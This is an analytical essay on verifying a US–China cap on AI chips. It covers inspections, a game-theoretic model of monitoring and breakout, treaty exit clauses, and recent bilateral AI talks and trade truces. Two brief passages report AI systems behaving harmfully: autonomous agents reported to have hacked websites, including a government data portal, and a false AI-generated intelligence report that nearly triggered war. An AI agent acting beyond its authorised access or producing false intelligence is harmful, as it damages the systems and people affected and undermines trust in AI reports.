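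Splitting chips among small sites may hide them from satellites, but it involves more people. Hiding a million chips in groups of 5,000 would take 200 sites, each with builders, electricians and technicians. Baker and colleagues propose giving these people safe ways to report violations and letting inspectors interview them. National intelligence agencies would recruit their own sources. These methods need little new technology, and a confidential reporting scheme could start quickly. They work less well when a government needs fewer people or watches them more closely. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, but a secret project today could use AI for much of the engineering and employ fewer people.

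### What inspectors could do today

Inspectors could begin verifying a ceiling on chips with registers, visits, cameras and production accounts. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. For example, an inspector in the building doesn't need a chip to be tamper-proof to know where it is. Such access would be politically difficult, because both governments would have to accept foreign inspectors in commercially and militarily important buildings for years.

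Rules about what chips do will take longer to verify. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They are fairly hopeful even though they assume rapid algorithmic progress and training spread across many small sites. They are much less optimistic about AI in weapons, because weapons move around and hold secrets that armed forces won't share.

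*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that governments could lose much of their leverage over chip production between about 2032 and 2036, as manufacturing spreads and developers learn to train across scattered sites. The paper also estimates that metered chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 if companies began work on them now. An agreement that waited for these chips might therefore come too late, but one that started with inspectors could add them later.

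Violations of any agreement meant to prevent a particular capability will also get harder to detect, because better algorithms let a dangerous training run fit into a smaller building. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a run that needs 10,000 H100s today would, within a year, fit in a site too small for satellites to find reliably. A ceiling meant only to keep the two stocks roughly equal is less affected, because a few thousand hidden chips would matter little beside a million.

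### Protecting trade and military secrets

Inspectors who only count chips don't need to see most of what companies want to hide. In a data centre they need to see racks, labels and a few running machines, and the host can cover screens and unrelated equipment. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the host country accompany inspectors at all times. Interviewers can also keep to questions that both sides have agreed on.

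A chip factory's accounts are sensitive because comparing wafers with finished chips reveals the plant's yield, one of a chipmaker's most valuable secrets, and delivery records show how much each customer buys. A neutral agency could hold these figures and tell the two governments only whether the accounts balance and, if not, by how many chips they are off.

Military sites need stricter arrangements. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. If an armed force housed its chips in separate buildings with few entrances, inspectors could count the chips going in and out without seeing what they were used for. Counting would be much harder on an ordinary base, where inspectors would have to search every vehicle that could carry a box of processors.

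Signal-delay checks can also keep a chip's exact location private. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which a secure chip times its own signals to a landmark and reports only that it is in an allowed area. The signal need not identify the chip to the landmark. A government might accept this for chips whose exact location it wants to keep secret, as long as the inspectors trust the hardware.

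If an agreement also restricts training, inspectors will have to test models and code that companies would never hand to a rival. Baker and colleagues propose running these tests on a small computer cluster that both sides guard. The inspecting side would supply and operate the machines so it could trust the results. The inspected side would control the room, block radio signals, search people on their way out and allow only a very short answer to leave, such as "pass" or "fail". For sensors in data centres, both countries could use the same simple, published design and take a random sample apart to look for hidden functions.

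None of this can hide the size of each country's stock or how fast it is growing, since the agreement exists to establish those facts. China would probably give up more secrecy than the United States, because outsiders already know a good deal about what American companies buy and much less about what Chinese factories make.

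## Making compliance worthwhile and planning for violation and exit

Inspectors who could go anywhere without notice would catch almost any cheating, but few governments would admit them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, blame much of the failure to control arms on this conflict between verification and military secrecy. They think the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a government that wants to prove its compliance could let inspectors in. Governments often refuse because inspectors would also see things that would help the other side in a war.

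### When reassurance is dangerous

Coe and Vaynman argue that an agreement must meet two conditions. Each side must be likely enough to detect cheating that the other would rather comply. But what each side learns from monitoring must not be so useful that it would rather exploit that knowledge than keep the agreement. Inspections are unnecessary when each side can detect cheating through its own intelligence gathering, as with battleships in 1922. If only inspections can detect cheating, and they also reveal a lot of other information, there may be no level of access that both sides can accept.

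Iraq is their starkest case. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But Saddam lived in them, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt. A refusal by Beijing to open a building would likewise be weak evidence of hidden chips.

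A state may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which the Admiralty considered tolerable only while other countries didn't know. Inspections of a chip plant could put China in the same position. If inspectors learned that SMIC gets few working AI chips from each wafer, Washington might tighten its export controls instead of bargaining. A neutral agency could keep the yield secret but not the total stock of chips, which would reveal much of the same weakness.

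Commercial data centres are less of a problem, since private companies own them and they hold few military secrets. Inspectors would still learn how the power and cooling work, which would help a government planning sabotage. Chips on a military base are the hardest case, because a search for them could reveal almost anything else there.

In negotiating the INF Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections of missile facilities "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. It settled for much narrower access, knowing that the Soviet Union could hide some violations. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning also suggests that higher limits need less intrusive monitoring. One hidden nuclear weapon matters much more if a country is allowed none than if it is allowed a hundred. Similarly, 10,000 hidden chips would add 1% to a legal stock of a million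 but double a legal stock of 10,000. A lower limit restrains countries more, but it requires more intrusive inspections, which governments are less likely to accept.

Better sensors would ease the conflict by reducing the need for visits. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute without the other side's cooperation. A third-party inspectorate could also help, but only if each government believed the other had no spies in it.

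### How much monitoring is enough?

In a model published in November 2026, Gan quantifies the incentive to cheat. A leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause AI development while their stocks of compute keep growing. Each can comply or secretly continue development. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither develops AI, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one succeeds in a breakout. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

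| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by developing AI whatever the other does. Developing gives it a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other develops. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

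Monitoring makes a breakout a gamble. If the rival finds out within the response window, it restarts its own programme, and the cheater gets only 1.0. If the chance of escaping detection is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2*p* + 1.0(1 − *p*). This equals 2.5, the value of complying, when *p* is about 68%, so inspectors have to catch only about 32% of breakouts in time. With a 12-month window, that requires a detection rate of about 0.0319 a month, at which inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a continuing violation.

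Both countries must also think the monitoring is worth its cost. A pause gains each of them 1.5 over a race, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 times the number of findings a month. Neither country will therefore accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.0556 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors need at least 6.89 months to have a 32% chance of catching a breakout, and Gan calls this the critical window. If the response window is shorter, deterring a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth.

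The window shrinks as the pause goes on because compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats later starts with more chips, so it takes less time to overtake the paused leader.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
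| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, paying for enough monitoring would leave each country with less than the 1.0 it gets from racing, so the agreement fails even though the leader is still as far ahead as it was on the first day.

The date is not a forecast, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The baseline also assumes a weak follower, whose own research is equivalent to what 1.7% of the leader's compute could do. In a variant where that figure is about 7%, closer to China's share of the chips that Epoch AI could trace, cooperation ends at month 8.0. Gan's monitoring cost covers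 only resources. If governments also counted the danger of exposing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman describe, they would fund less monitoring and the agreement would end sooner.

Deterrence in this sense is also weaker than most governments would want. If a government attempts a breakout anyway, it still has a 68% chance of success. Even with the most monitoring both countries would accept, the chance would be about 51% at the start of the pause. Reducing that to 10% would take more than three times as much monitoring as either would accept. The model describes governments that cheat only when cheating benefits them on average, so it offers little reassurance about one that misjudges the odds or wants to gamble.

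### If the agreement limits chips instead

In Gan's model, the time a follower needs to catch up falls as a pause goes on because compute keeps growing. An agreement that stopped the growth of chips would largely prevent this. With growth set to zero in Gan's equations, the follower needs about 15 months to catch up instead of 12, and that time no longer falls during the pause. If the agreement allowed slow growth, the time would fall more slowly.

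A chips-only agreement, however, would not pause development, because companies would keep improving AI on the chips they had. The risk of catastrophe would therefore fall less, and both governments would gain less from complying. If the risk under the agreement were 15% instead of 10%, with Gan's other inputs unchanged, the critical window would rise from 6.9 months to 9.8. Cooperation would then end at about month 8 if compute kept growing, but a steady 15-month window would still be long enough.

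Cheating would also be different, because it would mean adding chips. Gan assumes that a developer at full speed puts half its compute into making AI more capable, and that research speeds up with the square root of the compute it uses. On those assumptions, a country with a million legal chips that used another 100,000 hidden chips entirely for research would speed up its research by about 10%. To double its research speed, it would have to hide 1.5 million chips.

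That makes a ceiling fairly robust against small violations. But the same country could openly move its legal chips from serving customers to research, speeding up that research by about 40%. Negotiators worried about a sudden sprint would therefore need to watch for such shifts, or at least require notice of large ones, which would bring back some of the intrusive monitoring that a simple chip count avoids.

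### Why unequal rivals might sign

A country that expects to win the race has a reason to refuse a cap. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that even a country with an 80% chance of winning may do better by joining, depending on how much it values victory and how likely it thinks catastrophe is. For example, if the race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, a country with an 80% chance of winning if the world survives has only a 48% chance of winning overall. A leading country that thinks the danger is 2% will find this argument much less persuasive.

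The leader may also expect its advantage to shrink, in which case it gains most from an early cap. The follower might accept a freeze that leaves it behind if it expects to fall further behind without one, as Japan did in 1922. According to *Introducing Plan A*, China would welcome an enforced tie because it is currently losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that Beijing sees it this way. China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production, and it may not believe that trailing by about eight months in AI is fatal. The AI Futures Project replied that if China did catch up, Washington would have more reason to want a deal. But both governments would have to want a deal at the same time, and each is likely to want one most when the other feels most confident.

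Terms that please one side tend to alienate the other. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would attract Beijing by giving Chinese companies algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

The formula for sharing the limit determines much of this. Suppose the leader has 10 million H100-equivalents and the follower has 1 million. The table shows what five rules would allow after five years.

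| Rule | Leader (millions) | Follower (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze both stocks | 10 | 1 | 10:1 |
| Equal ceilings of 10 million | 10 | 10 | 1:1 |
| A 5:3 ratio, with the leader held at 10 million | 10 | 6 | 1.7:1 |
| Both may grow 20% a year | 24.9 | 2.5 | 10:1 |
| Both may add 1 million a year | 15 | 6 | 2.5:1 |

Equal ceilings are the easiest to defend in public, but in Gan's model they are also the most fragile. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, less than the critical window. The two could not begin a pause unless monitoring became much cheaper. An unequal ratio gives the leader more time to respond but leaves the follower more exposed if the leader breaks out. It also risks the resentment that the naval ratio caused in Japan.

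Percentage growth is less neutral than it sounds, because it preserves the leader's advantage and widens the gap from 9 million chips to more than 22 million. Equal additions are a better compromise, since the leader never has to remove a chip and the ratio improves for the follower. But an allowance is useful only to a country that can fill it, and China can't yet easily make enough advanced chips to add a million a year. An American promise to sell it chips might therefore matter more to Beijing than the ceiling itself.

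Selling chips to the follower would shorten the leader's window, though, so payments in another form may be safer. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, suggest giving countries subsidised access to finished models if they agree not to develop frontier models themselves. That might suit a smaller country, but China would hardly give up its own AI industry for a service that the United States could switch off. Money or lower tariffs would be harder to take back, so the leader would want to pay in instalments as inspectors confirmed each year's count. If the leader was the reluctant party, the follower could instead offer minerals or accept more inspections than it conducted.

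Gan's results suggest that the leader has a self-interested reason to offer the follower generous terms. If the leader expects 60% of strategic control instead of half, the follower has less to gain from complying and more to gain from a breakout, and cooperation ends at month 2.9 instead of 18.9. If the leader expects only 45%, cooperation lasts until month 25.7. A one-sided bargain would therefore require the most monitoring of the disadvantaged party, which would also resent the bargain most.

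The two governments don't have to sign for the same reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims of arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that the Nixon administration combined them in the ABM Treaty. Washington could likewise sign a chip agreement to slow China down, while Beijing signs it to stop the gap from widening. They would probably not both be right, but an agreement can last a long time while the parties disagree about which of them it favors.

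### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think China would sign a treaty in order to cheat. They expect American companies to obey it because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own companies didn't. China would also gain from slowing everyone else while it tried to catch up. They compare the cheating they expect to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet violations during the Cold War. They would rather have the United States and its allies deny China chips, software and talent for as long as they can.

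An American company that hid 50,000 chips would indeed risk prosecution and leaks from its own employees, while a Chinese company doing the same might be following orders. Coe and Vaynman draw a different conclusion from this contrast. They argue that the more open country needs inspection rights more, because outsiders can learn a good deal about it without inspections. The United States pressed for inspections during the Cold War for that reason, and the Soviet Union resisted.

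Dodge and Hochberg are less convincing on verification, which they call almost impossible. They cite smuggling and Chinese use of American cloud services, but these are ways around the present controls, which they want to extend. Denial will also fail unless Washington can find out where its chips go, and that knowledge would make a ceiling easier to check.

The usual reply is that an agreement between rivals shouldn't rely on trust. *Introducing Plan A* proposes terms that benefit each side even if the other is trying as hard as it can to cheat. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse quote Vice President JD Vance, who said he didn't know whether the United States would pause if AI became too dangerous, partly because China might not. They see this doubt about China as a technical problem that verification could solve. They admit, however, that nobody can predict AI progress as well as nuclear inspectors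 can calculate how long a state would need to make enough uranium for one bomb.

Verification also achieves nothing if the government that discovers a violation does not act. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which published Dodge and Hochberg's article, argues that Washington has usually been reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the negotiating process. It adds that the United States often keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped. This is the sceptics' best argument, because better sensors would not solve the problem. The Krasnoyarsk radar is a partial counterexample, since the United States kept complaining until Moscow dismantled it, but that took six years. War on the Rocks cautions that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. After a small breach of a chip ceiling, for instance, both countries might still be better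 off keeping the agreement than ending it.

### Responding in proportion

In Gan's model, a country can respond to a violation only by restarting its own programme. The threat to restart is credible because racing is worth more to that country (1.0) than waiting (0.6). It becomes less credible as governments grow more afraid of AI, although the same fear makes a pause attractive. In a 2026 scenario where an immediate race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough for the threat to work, and cooperation then holds until month 10.4.

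Threats of smaller responses are easier to believe. If inspectors couldn't account for 2,000 chips, they could start with a question and a visit, since the chips may have broken or been poorly recorded. If they found 50,000 unregistered chips in one building, the injured government could have the right to install 50,000 extra chips of its own until the violator gave up the unregistered ones. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 similarly let a party exceed its limit if it felt threatened by another country's shipbuilding, and let the other parties raise their limits in proportion. Above some larger number of chips, the injured side could stop its payments or chip sales, and finally stop observing the ceiling.

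Writing these steps into the agreement would partly answer the complaint about American reluctance. A president would need less political courage to use a right that an inspectors' report had already triggered than to denounce a violation and invent a punishment. Gan assumes that every finding is true, but real inspectors will miscount. To avoid acting on a false alarm, they would need to confirm a large discrepancy by a second method before anyone installed more chips.

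Matching also works only if the injured country can do it quickly. A government whose companies had stopped ordering advanced chips would wait months for new ones. Each party could keep a sealed reserve of uninstalled chips under joint inspection, although a cheater could also seize its own reserve.

Plan A's response, destroying the rival's compute, is much harsher. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no decision procedure. It also points out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the evidence of dangerous AI might come from a panel of experts who disagree. A country whose economy depended less on AI might even start the destruction for its own advantage. The AI Futures Project answered that even loosely structured bargaining would improve on the present situation and invited better designs.

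The parties to a chip ceiling would also need a forum for disputes. The ABM Treaty's joint commission is a reasonable model, but it could not settle disputes, and a body with one American and one Chinese vote could not either. The parties could let neutral technical experts decide questions of fact, such as how many chips are in a building, and leave the response to governments.

The body would need a deadline. In Gan's model, cooperation ends at month 18.9 if the injured country can restart without delay, at month 14.8 if it needs one month, and at month 10.9 if it needs two. Each month of delay ends cooperation about four months sooner. A government that had to wait three months for a ruling before it could respond would lose most of the benefit of early detection. The agreement should therefore allow a government to take limited countermeasures while the experts are still working, provided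 that the government reverses them if it turns out to be wrong.

### Duration, review and withdrawal

Finke has studied how an AI agreement should end, using arms and environmental treaties as precedents. None of the treaties he surveyed specifies the conditions under which its purpose would be met and it could lapse. They mostly deal with early withdrawal. For a limit on training compute, he recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

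A fixed term makes an agreement easier to sign, because a government that comes to regret it knows when it will end. But Finke points out that developers who expect the limit to lapse will prepare for its expiry, and that everyone with a stake in the outcome will lobby at the same time. A chip company could have buildings, power and orders ready when the limit expires. The parties could reduce the rush by deciding a year in advance whether to renew, or by agreeing that the ceiling would rise in steps if they didn't.

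Five years is also far longer than Gan's 18.9 months, so an agreement that let compute grow would need reviews well before the end of its term. Those reviews should cover the speed of detection as well as the limit. Gan gives the example of a rule that inspectors must find a breakout within a year, which suits the start of a pause, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up. By month 12 the follower needs only 8.6 months, so inspectors who found a new breakout after ten months would meet the standard but be too late. A freeze on chips would make reviews less urgent, though the parties would still want them as algorithms improved.

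Most arms treaties let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and in practice each party judges that for itself. The START treaty of 1991 required six months' notice, and New START required three. The Paris climate agreement requires a year, and no party could give notice in its first three years. Russia suspended its participation in New START without withdrawing, so a chip agreement should also specify what the other parties may do if inspections stop.

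Omitting a withdrawal clause would not prevent exit either. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can sometimes leave after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outside country with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories might qualify.

Finke recommends requiring four months' notice before withdrawal, which is shorter than the notice period in about 70% of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and has begun building a data centre. The fastest such project took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the data centre was finished. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

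The four-month notice period is well below the critical window of 6.89 months, but that window starts when a breakout begins in secret, and some of it passes before anyone notices. With formal notice, the other side can begin preparing immediately. If the departing country kept to the ceiling until its notice expired and then needed another four months to build, its rival would have eight months. If it had already put up the buildings and bought the power equipment, the rival would have little more than four. The agreement could therefore require each side to declare large data-centre construction as well as installed chips.

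The notice period would do real damage if it also bound the victim of a violation. If a government discovered a breakout but had to wait four months before exceeding the limit itself, the follower's catch-up time in Gan's model would have to be at least 10.9 months, and it falls below that after about the fourth month of the pause. The default rules of international law are not much quicker. Under the Vienna Convention, a party can suspend a bilateral treaty after a material breach, but it must give three months' notice except in cases of special urgency. A chip agreement should therefore apply its notice period only to governments that choose to leave, and give those that have been cheated a separate right to respond within days.

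Planning for exit also means deciding what the departing country may keep. If China bought a million American chips under the agreement and then withdrew, it would still have the chips, and inspectors would no longer know where they were. The seller could require the chips to stay under inspection after withdrawal, but it could not easily enforce that, which is another reason to deliver them gradually.

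## Starting from what Washington and Beijing have agreed

Any ceiling on chips would have to come from talks that are still at an early stage. By December 2026 the United States and China had a dialogue on AI, a promised channel for reporting incidents, and two understandings about human control of weapons. None of these limits chips. The two governments have come closer to mutual restraint in their trade truces, under which each holds back export controls that would hurt the other.

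### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese delegation objected to American export controls restricting China's AI industry. The meeting produced no limit, notification system or joint statement, and the two governments did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

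Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). The agreement is purely a declaration. It doesn't define control, and neither country can check how the other applies it. They could probably agree because neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine anyway.

Little more happened until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report, says that Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The summit produced no other agreement on AI. The report also mentions a new worry, Anthropic's model Mythos, which the company had withheld from the public so that hackers could not exploit it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep such models away from non-state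 actors.

The first session took place in September during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led it. Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the presidents agreed to hold another session in November and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version). The White House described the same outcomes but called the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Mint reported that Beijing replied that it respected the American wording.

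The channel would be used for notification and would set no limits, and Trump ruled out going further. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to share its work with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The channel's value will depend on details the two governments have not published. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel. The same article describes a case where the channel might help. OpenAI had acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American AI agents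 did the same to Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need a quick way to convince Beijing that it had not ordered an attack.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but he described the agreement in two ways. One version was that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The other, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports, was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second is much weaker, because it would let a commander order an attack and then leave drones to choose every target.

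The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so nobody can check the text to settle which version is right. In the Chinese account, Xi says more generally that AI should always remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Like the 2024 nuclear statement, the Shenzhen understanding is only a declaration.

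The two countries' armed forces hold their own talks. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. But they have not finished the accident-prevention memorandum that Beijing announced after Xi's September visit. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement within the US administration.

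The two governments scheduled the next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN. Earlier that month, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). As of 5 December, it is unclear whether the session took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could reschedule the session if it did not happen.

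### Truces over chips and minerals

Trade negotiators were exchanging concessions during the period when the AI talks were producing declarations. China dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, and it has used that dominance to respond to American technology controls. It accounts for 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

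In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for Biden's wider chip controls. In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, it began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. Shortages soon worried American manufacturers. In May Washington required licences for sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the requirement in July after the two sides negotiated over rare earths. That summer it also let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip there.

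The pattern repeated in the autumn. Washington extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and Beijing announced much broader controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025, and each government then suspended its newest measures for a year.

| Measure | What it restricts | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese minerals ban, December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | China has suspended it until 27 January 2027 |
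| Chinese military-use ban, December 2024 | Dual-use goods for American military users | Still in force |
| Chinese rare-earth licensing, April 2025 | Seven rare earths | The truce did not suspend it |
| Chinese rare-earth expansion, October 2025 | More materials and related technology | China has suspended it until 10 January 2027 |
| US licences for design software, May 2025 | Software for designing chips | Washington lifted the requirement in July 2025 |
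| US ownership rule, September 2025 | Exports to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones | Washington suspended it for a year in November 2025 |

In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. On 24 November Beijing also extended its pause on the minerals ban, which was due to expire three days later. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, who presented the decision as a sign of goodwill and flexibility. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, stressed how little it changed, saying that general licensing continues and that the extension lasts only two months.

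These truces are reciprocal, which makes them closer to arms control than the chip controls are. But the governments are restraining their use of export controls, so a successful truce puts more chips and minerals into circulation, whereas a ceiling would do the opposite.

Some parts of compliance are easy to observe without factory inspections. Governments publish their suspensions, and an American magnet buyer knows within weeks whether a shipment has arrived. It is harder to tell whether a government that issues licences slowly is cheating or just slow. In September the White House said the two sides were still working to return rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels". It didn't give a figure for those levels, although in the same statement it gave one for Chinese purchases of American coal, at least 10 million metric tons (CBS News). Without an agreed tonnage for rare earths, neither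 government can prove a shortfall.

The truces also leave room for new restrictions. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. China's Commerce Ministry said this violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. Outsiders can't judge the accusation because they don't know exactly what the leaders promised each other.

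Beijing nevertheless extended the minerals pause eight days after the American rule. That suggests the truce can survive a serious dispute, probably because both economies would suffer if it collapsed. The truce also held because Chinese officials blamed divisions within the US administration for the new curbs and wanted to protect their relationship with Trump, according to Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. An arrangement that depends so much on one president is a weak foundation for a longer agreement.

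Short-term agreements also cause problems. Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China the day after Beijing extended its pause, and most of the truce has to be renegotiated by 10 January. A two-month term may suit tariffs, which a government can change overnight, but a company planning a data centre needs to know the rules for several years. The threats behind the truce will also lose some force as American buyers find other sources of minerals and Chinese companies find other sources of chips.

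### Talk first or bargain now?

MacCarthy and Schonander proposed in July 2026 that the AI talks stay technical and leave out export controls. The Geneva meeting is good evidence for this approach, since the argument over controls crowded out much of what the two sides might have discussed. At least one Chinese scholar, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, agrees. He told AFP that discussing chip exports in separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere", according to TAG24. Technical talks would still have plenty to cover. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

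The separation is hard to maintain, though, because China's Commerce Ministry places the AI dialogue within the trade consultations, and Bessent and He Lifeng lead both. Officials who negotiate over both model testing and minerals will know what each concession is worth. This may spoil the atmosphere, as Sun fears, but it also means that the people who would have to trade chip relief for a chip limit already meet regularly.

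A War on the Rocks article recommends confidence-building measures as a more realistic goal than arms control. Great powers show little interest in new treaties, but the United States and China both want to avoid accidents. According to the article, a false AI-generated intelligence report nearly started a war between the two countries during the American military operation against Iran in spring 2026.

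The Cold War record gives this view some support. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. They opened nuclear risk reduction centres in the late 1980s and extended their role to cyber incidents in 2013. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference. But such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing military information under the Vienna Document, a European transparency agreement. War on the Rocks also concedes that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself.

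The Cold War is weaker evidence that confidence has to come before limits. The superpowers worked on communication and limits at the same time, and signed their agreement on preventing incidents at sea in May 1972, one day before the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defence. The treaty came nine years after the hotline. A similar wait would be a serious problem for limits on chips, because China may by then make most of its own.

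The case for negotiating limits soon is that the American lead gives Washington something to offer. Bessent says China is probably "many years behind" in building its own chip stack, so the lead may last longer in hardware than in models. If the hardware lead is going to shrink, an American promise of access to chips or chipmaking machines is worth more to Beijing now than it will be in 2032.

Trump, by contrast, sees the same lead as a reason to keep going. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks that Trump's confidence makes him more willing to talk, but that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, sounded slightly more open to an agreement. He described the administration as willing to make "a deal of some kind" with China while insisting on a favourable balance of power in the region.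 It would be hard to persuade Beijing to accept a deal that only preserved that balance.

Chinese officials and scholars have mostly asked for something else. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun wants the two countries to promote AI's development as well as its governance. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, wants Washington to take concrete steps to undo the damage from its latest chip rule. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University emphasises carrying out what the leaders have already agreed. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University is gloomier and warns against "excessive illusions" about summits, arguing that the United States has already chosen strategic competition. None of these positions includes a cap on China's own chips, so Beijing would probably want relief from export controls in exchange for accepting one.

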